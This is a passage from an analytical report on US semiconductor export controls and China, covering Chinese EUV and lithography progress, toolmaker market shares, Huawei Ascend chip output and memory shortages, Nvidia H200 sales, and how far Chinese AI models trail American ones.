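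A good laboratory result may not lead to a commercial product. Gigaphoton's EUV light source ran at 118 watts for ten minutes in 2014, about eight times Langdao's figure, but chipmakers still have only ASML's EUV sources for mass production.

ASML had early demonstration machines with light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and needed another eleven or twelve years to reach 250 watts in commercial production. If China took as long from its 2025 prototype, it would reach 250 watts in 2036 or 2037. Chinese engineers may go faster because they know which approach works and have old ASML parts to study. But they need mirrors, wafer stages and alignment systems, for which China has hardly any suppliers. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that South Korean experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

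Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Researchers who depend on state money also need to show results. The prototypes are still real progress, since China now has machines and light sources that can help its engineers test photoresists and mirrors. They have narrowed the research gap by several years but have not given any Chinese fab an EUV machine it can use.

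### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers

ASML's Dassen warns that wider curbs would help Chinese competitors, and many critics say the existing curbs already have. Researchers cannot observe how Chinese toolmakers would have fared without the controls, so they have used other comparisons.

CSIS's *True Impact* paper, by Gregory Allen, looks at the years before the controls. In 2006, a Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for domestic companies to make immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The programme should now be ahead of that schedule if the controls had greatly accelerated it, but the first immersion machines went into series production about a year and a half late, and 2030 is still the realistic date for working chips from the EUV prototype. The comparison is imperfect because official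 targets are often too hopeful and the planners of 2015 could expect to buy foreign parts.

Allen also found that the combined research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls began in 2018, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the 2022 rules may have made it harder for these companies to get American parts and advice, or that Chinese fabs may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign tools that they ordered fewer domestic ones. The data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, a serious gap because a Huawei-linked developer worked on the country's first production immersion machine.

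Allen also looks at other industries, such as solar, where China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them with no American export controls on that equipment. He concludes that the difficulty of the technology predicts Chinese progress better than the controls do. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, likewise found that Chinese industrial policy fell short where a few strong companies guarded specialised knowledge, a description that fits lithography best.

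There is also good evidence that the push to replace American technology began before the 2022 controls. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecom firm ZTE from American chips. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers, to work full time on removing American technology from its production, though it was not yet under any significant American controls. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies keener to buy domestic tools but doubts that this was enough to improve the tools, since the 2022 rules also cut off foreign help.

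The timing of some market gains supports the critics more strongly. According to CSET, China's share of world sales of polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between layers, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Hwatsing accounted for nearly all of the gain. Piotech, which specializes in deposition tools, won most of its market share in 2023 and 2024. CSET says the controls "almost certainly" contributed to demand for Chinese tools, though its market data cannot separate their effect from that of subsidies.

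A company cannot design, test and sell a competitive polishing tool within a year, so Hwatsing's must have existed before the October 2022 rules, which probably drove customers towards it. The Korean companies that faced Japanese controls in 2019 responded similarly, adding production capacity without increasing their research spending. On this evidence, the American controls have done more to close the production gap than the research gap.

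China's state chip funds raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* treats this growth as proof that the controls backfired. But the first fund came before the controls and the larger ones came after, so the growth could reflect either the controls or a policy China already had. The controls also don't explain all the research done after 2018. Liu and colleagues' finding about the 2007 American rule suggests that controls can raise research spending a great deal, but the average firm in their study did not have to replace an entire foreign supply chain.

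Lithography fits Dassen's warning least well, because it has been under tight control for longest and Chinese companies have the smallest share of it. But Chinese fabs bought so many of ASML's DUV machines in 2023 and 2024 that they had little reason to try a domestic one. The MATCH Act would give them a reason, since the fabs it would cut off from ASML include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, the first customers for the Chinese immersion machines.

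Dassen is therefore probably right that the bill would help Chinese lithography companies find customers, but it might not help them build machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the version before Congress in spring 2026 also named toolmakers, including SMEE and SiCarrier, as covered organisations. If Japan enforced matching rules, those companies could lose the Japanese components they still need. In the first few years, that would probably cost them more than the extra orders would bring in.

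Allen argues that no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools, and that half-measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. If he is right, relaxing the controls would bring back some sales but would not make China dependent on foreign tools again. In a later CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) agrees that controls can delay China but says they cannot secure a lasting American lead, which would take sustained investment in research at home.

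### Chinese patents and American science

American policy also tries to slow the flow of scientific knowledge to China. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) measured how much Chinese inventions still draw on American science. They linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases, then calculated each country's share of the papers for each phrase.

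China's share of this research rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. The pattern also held among papers in leading journals. By 2025, China also had a larger share of semiconductor patents than the United States.

The method measures who publishes on a subject, which may differ from whose work an inventor used. Suppose 1,000 papers mention a technique, 300 of them Chinese and 150 American. A patent that mentions it counts as 30% Chinese and 15% American, even if the inventor learned everything from a single American paper. Because China now publishes more papers than any other country, its share would have risen even if Chinese inventors had not changed what they read.

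Chen and Esposito partly address this by identifying where each phrase first appeared. Of the phrases less than ten years old when a patent used them, 46% originated in China in 2025, up from 7% in 2000, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. The United States remained far ahead in older phrases, with 41% compared with China's 3%. The typical phrase in a Chinese patent is decades old, so most of the underlying ideas came from abroad. However, those ideas are in published papers, which export controls cannot withdraw.

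The study does not estimate the effect of the controls. The Chinese share had been rising for two decades before October 2022, and there is no comparison group of inventors unaffected by the controls. The study is also a poor guide to the tools discussed here. The knowledge that keeps ASML ahead, such as how Zeiss polishes a mirror or how to keep a light source running for months, is mostly in company records and engineers' heads, so a country can lead in lithography papers and still be unable to build a competitive machine.

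### Who replaced the lost American sales

*The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) summarises a European Commission study in which American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% and other countries seem to have filled the gap. Klement concludes that the controls merely shifted American companies' profits to other countries.

That conclusion does not follow for chipmaking tools, because trade figures record where a machine ships from, not which company made it. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion from China in their 2025 fiscal years, although direct US tool shipments there fell by 34% to about $2 billion. The three companies have large factories in Singapore and Malaysia. In 2025, Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, over 17% more than in 2024, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than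 double the 2024 total.

CSIS traced the same shift over a longer period. In 2016 the three American companies sold $1.10 of equipment in China for every dollar's worth that the United States exported there, and by 2024 they sold $3.10. Some of the apparent backfill by foreign countries was therefore American companies supplying China from abroad. The foreign direct product rule now covers much of that trade, but when controls applied only to exports from the United States, they encouraged companies to move production abroad.

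Between 2020 and 2025 China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis that KrASIA republished. But from 2016 to 2024 the three big American toolmakers also increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere, as did ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Japanese testing company Advantest. If allied companies had simply been replacing American suppliers, the American companies would have lost sales while the allied ones gained them. Allen attributes the growth to Chinese fabs stockpiling tools from all suppliers before the next round of controls.

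CSET's worldwide market shares also show few cases of allied companies gaining at the expense of American ones. In dry etching, American companies lost 4 percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2024, and every other country except China also lost share. In deposition, the American share held steady at about 61%, while Japan lost roughly 5.5 points and China gained about as much. The Netherlands gained 11 points in lithography, almost entirely from Japan, because the United States no longer had a large lithography company.

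Over the past year, Chinese toolmakers have also taken business from allied companies. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric's combined sales to China of tools that form circuits on wafers fell by nearly 20% in their last fiscal year, according to TrendForce (2026), citing Nikkei. Some of the fall must be due to the end of stockpiling. Japanese makers of testing and packaging equipment still increased their sales, and Chinese firms lost ground worldwide in that equipment in 2025.

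Market Business News' *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* describes an October 2026 working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who used a model of world trade to estimate the value of allied cooperation. They compared no special controls on adversaries, American controls alone, and controls by several countries together. In the model, joint controls reduced the target countries' imports of controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone. The result depends on how easily buyers in the model can switch suppliers, and it covers only imports, not the tools that Chinese fabs buy at home.

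## Huawei's AI chips and the memory they need

Washington worries about Chinese toolmakers mainly because of the AI chips that Chinese fabs could make with their machines. Huawei designs most of those chips, under the name Ascend, and SMIC makes the newest ones. In the autumn of 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also admitted that Huawei could not make enough even for its Chinese customers.

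### What 1.5 million Ascend chips amount to

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared Huawei's chip output with Nvidia's in a 2026 report. It estimated how much of each kind of memory, the part Huawei finds hardest to get, the company could obtain in 2026, and calculated that this would be enough for 1.5 million chips. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch then converted them to equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor that began shipping in 2022. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100.

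The 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory, probably similar to phone memory, while the 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The older 910C also needs HBM. The last column of this table is derived from Epoch's figures.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
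| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be about 6.6 times as fast. Huawei's chips would therefore have 3.8% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

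The figure for smuggled memory is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch treated two distributors' above-normal revenue as smuggling and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. But smuggled memory is a small part of the total, and the total also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The estimate excludes other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch assumes, the whole country's output is still only about 5% of Nvidia's.

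Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) rates the 950PR much higher, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The two ratings are probably based on different number formats. The 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support. That is almost exactly the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers.

Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a finished AI model is answering questions. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a 950DT ran its software at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). That result falls between the 950DT's rated arithmetic speed, about a quarter of the B200's, and the rated speed at which it moves data, half of the B200's. Training a new model on Ascend chips has been harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its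 R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch.

### A steady lag and a widening ratio

Epoch concludes that Huawei's published plans for the rest of the decade would keep it three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The figures here for the 960 and 970 assume that Huawei doubles performance with each generation, as it intends. Those for the 980 come from Inc. Russia, a business magazine.

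| Ascend chip | Due | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Nearest Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 2026 | 1,000 | Half an H100 (2022) |
| 960 | 2027 | 2,000 | H100 (2022) |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 4,000 | Close to the B200 (late 2024) |
| 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | Under half of a Rubin (2026) |

When the leader speeds up, a constant lag in years becomes a wider gap in performance. The speed of Nvidia's best chip roughly doubled between 2022 and late 2024, then almost quadrupled by 2026, when Rubin reached 17,500 trillion operations a second. The best chip from a company two years behind would therefore have been about half as fast as Nvidia's at the end of 2024 and a little over a quarter as fast in 2026.

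Nvidia's speed advantage over Huawei is also growing. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost 7 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. Epoch expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, but this assumes that the 950 will still be Huawei's best chip. Huawei has since moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If it arrives in early 2027 with twice the speed of the 950, the ratio will be nearer 9. For 2028, Epoch expects a ratio between 9 and 18.

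Nvidia can raise performance in more ways than Huawei can. TSMC, which makes Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into each square millimetre, while SMIC's best process, N+3, fits 113 million. Both companies can put more silicon into one package, but Nvidia starts with denser silicon. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first phone chip built this way is in mass production, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack its own, denser circuits.

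Huawei also links more chips into one machine, with up to 8,192 processors in its new system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But distant chips in a system that large have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work close together. An earlier Huawei system of 384 chips drew nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. Linking more chips can make Huawei's machines competitive for some work, but it puts the company's limited supply of chips into fewer, larger machines.

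### SMIC's yields and the size of a chip

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips by multi-patterning on DUV machines. In March 2026 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* on a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made this way on its N+3 process. The firm judged that N+3 worked for phones but would not be viable for AI chips, whose larger size would lead to low yields. Yet Epoch and Tom's Hardware both say that SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip on N+3.

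The size of each piece of silicon, or die, explains most of the disagreement. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is much less likely to escape them. Suppose that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, which is Epoch's assumption. At the same rate of defects, yields for other sizes would be roughly these:

| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | 70% |
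| One of the two in an Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% |
| One of the two in an Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% |
| Nearly the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

Huawei shrank the dies when it moved from the 910C to the 950. A wafer holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, and the share that work is twice as high, so SMIC gets more than three times as many good dies per wafer. *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, May 2026) argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. TechInsights' March verdict still holds for the very large dies that Nvidia uses.

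Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Revenue could grow this much even if SMIC's yields are poor, because customers who can get few Nvidia chips may buy Huawei chips that would not sell in open competition. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer at SMIC to finishing an Ascend processor, compared with three months at TSMC for similar technology. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts in December 2026 would become finished chips around August 2027.

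### High-bandwidth memory

SMIC probably has the capacity to make far more Ascend chips than Huawei can finish, because the processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei can't get enough of. Ordinary memory chips are no longer much of a problem for China. CXMT, its largest producer, is the fourth-largest in the world by revenue and earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). HBM is much harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the chips, stack them and connect them through thousands of vertical wires.

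The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix in South Korea. A small difference in skill could produce this gap, because a stack works only if every layer does. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 96% chance of working, 72% of stacks will work, but if each has an 85% chance, only 27% will. CXMT decided to start production anyway because Chinese designers are so short of memory. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

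Sources disagree about how much HBM China already makes. Epoch's figure of 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM would require about a million stacks in 2026, but Tom's Hardware says no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM and has not said who makes it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM, so Epoch's figure may be too high.

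The shortage has also made Huawei's chips worse value. Epoch assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. In September Huawei raised the 950DT's price to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, the B300 provides more than six times as much computing power per dollar.

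### South Korea and the December 2024 memory controls

SK Hynix earned 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. A ban on American HBM alone would therefore have left China able to buy from the two largest suppliers, both Korean. In December 2024 BIS restricted Korean HBM too, on the ground that its makers use American tools.

BIS announced the rule on 2 December and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Washington had discussed the restrictions for months beforehand, so buyers also had time to prepare. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so this was enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei produced in all of 2025. In total,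 China accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung.

Samsung was more eager than SK Hynix to sell to China because it had won little business from Western makers of AI chips. HBM is now so scarce that Nvidia is considering putting less memory in its next flagship processor, and Samsung has other buyers for what it can no longer sell to China. The control costs South Korea much less in 2026 than it would have in 2024. If demand for AI chips fell, Korean companies would have more reason to want Chinese customers back.

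The United States has leverage over the two Korean companies because they use American tools and need American permission to import equipment for their memory plants in China, which are some of their biggest. This leverage has helped the United States control a product in which an ally is ahead, but it has not stopped all the leaks. Patel and colleagues found that distributors had attached HBM to processors that did not work, so that Chinese buyers could import the processors and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues say this route has probably closed but others may exist, and they want closer cooperation with South Korea on enforcement.

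### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch reports that Huawei had evaded American controls by using a shell company to buy more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. A 910B takes one die and a 910C takes two, so even if a fifth were lost in packaging, the Taiwanese dies would have been enough for nearly every Ascend chip of both years. The growth of nearly 60% therefore doesn't show that China was catching up in production, although SMIC did make some of the dies.

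Huawei's memory in those years was also mostly Korean. A teardown of the 910C, then its best chip, found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had designed the 910C, so it was evidence of a smaller research gap, but it showed little about the production gap. The 950 is better evidence about production, because Huawei depends far more on SMIC for its dies.

Only 16% of the Ascend chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026 contain Chinese HBM, and those chips have about 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. As CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, expand, Epoch expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to reach the equivalent of almost a million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each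 gigabyte, up from 2.7 times, so Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would only about double relative to Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China can produce 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Smuggling would not close the gap either, because smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic supply of HBM in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise its output to only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's share from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be 1% measured by arithmetic speed and 3.2% measured by memory speed, which is a fairer measure for some uses.

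The SemiAnalysis and Epoch forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said that SMIC's capacity would allow China to make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had unlimited HBM, over three times Epoch's figure. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch's 240,000. They also expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch expects it to last into 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it, and that chip accounts for half of Epoch's total.

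The two groups therefore agree that memory is the constraint. They differ mainly on how well Huawei could work around it, and so far Huawei has done better than SemiAnalysis expected.

### The H200 as a test of Nvidia's argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that keeping American chips out of China builds up Chinese rivals. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money for research and leads programmers to write software for its chips. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Around the same time he said Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero and the policy had "already largely backfired".

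DeepSeek's behaviour supports him. It worked with Huawei's engineers to adapt its V4 model to Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026, and did not give Nvidia the same early access. It has since published the software that runs its models on Ascend chips, which makes it easier for other companies to switch to them. Epoch expects this kind of cooperation could improve Huawei's software faster than its hardware.

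Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Extra customers let it charge higher prices, and the money may eventually pay for better chips, but Huawei cannot quickly use it to buy HBM that nobody in China can make. Until Chinese memory production grows, Huawei cannot replace all the computing power China loses without Nvidia's chips.

The US government tested Huang's argument by letting Nvidia sell the previously banned H200. When BIS began reviewing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

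For months, hardly any H200s reached China. American rules required customers to use the chips in China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. In July, Kessler called the exports to date "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing let in a first batch in August. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, but some 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (Reuters, in CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

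An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has better memory. The stock in Hong Kong therefore had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, which is slightly faster at running finished models. Buyers were evidently paying for training ability, Nvidia's software or a chip they could get without a year's wait.

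On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before and returned after 11 days. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently," Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

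Beijing's refusal of the H200 is strong evidence that selling the chip in 2026 would not have made China dependent on Nvidia again. The Chinese government was willing to leave its companies short of computing power to protect the market for domestic chips. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that a government that fears later demands will make this choice.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 in 2026 does not show whether the earlier bans were a mistake, because it fits both Huang's account and his critics'. According to ServerNews, Beijing's campaign for domestic chips intensified after the United States restricted the weaker H20 in 2025, and Huang can argue that permission to sell the H200 came too late. His critics can answer that China had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2006.

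Chinese companies are still ordering from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which American rules allow, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so it is unclear how many it will deliver. Meanwhile, Huawei has started selling Ascend chips in South Korea through local partners, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026). Huang's worry about foreign rivals could eventually come true there, but Xu has said Huawei will supply only a few customers abroad while it still has Chinese orders to fill.

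### Models months behind, hardware years behind

Chinese AI models trail the best American models by much less than Chinese chips trail the best American chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier leading scores from closed models, which companies only sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete.

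A short lag can still mean a large difference in quality, as it does for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index of many benchmarks and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released. Still, a gap of months is far smaller than one would expect if Chinese developers had only Chinese chips.

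Chinese companies also rented Nvidia processors in other Asian countries, and smugglers brought some into China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation, though several Chinese labs deny relying on it.

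Matching a known result also takes less computing power than reaching it first, since a developer can skip experiments that others have already tried. A country's computing power affects its best model's test scores, but it also limits how many people can use the model and how many new ideas researchers can try. China could therefore stay three months behind on benchmarks and still be much further behind in the use of AI.

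For these reasons, the small lag between Chinese and American models does not show that the chip controls failed or that computing power is unimportant. The controls could not fully test how much computing power matters while Chinese companies were free to rent the same chips abroad. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a better test. If computing power matters as much as American officials believe, the lag should grow during 2027.

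There are already some signs of this. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months. But American companies have also made distillation harder in recent months, so if Chinese models fall further behind, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the change comes from the rule. Models released in early 2027 may also have been trained before the rule took effect.

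The size of the rental business suggests that losing it will hurt. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The lower figure is more than three times Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia can replace its Chinese customers more easily than they can find another supplier, and it says that it will lose nothing overall because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

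Congress may tighten the restrictions further. According to Eastland, the defence bill includes provisions against remote access and a measure that would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of tracking their location or inventory. It would also include the MATCH Act's limits on the machines that SMIC and CXMT need to expand.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He also expects it to speed up Chinese alternatives, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reports. Orders for Huawei's 950DT have risen sharply since, but some companies that switched to it in the past two months will have to wait until the second half of 2027, UDN reports. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half the number that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.
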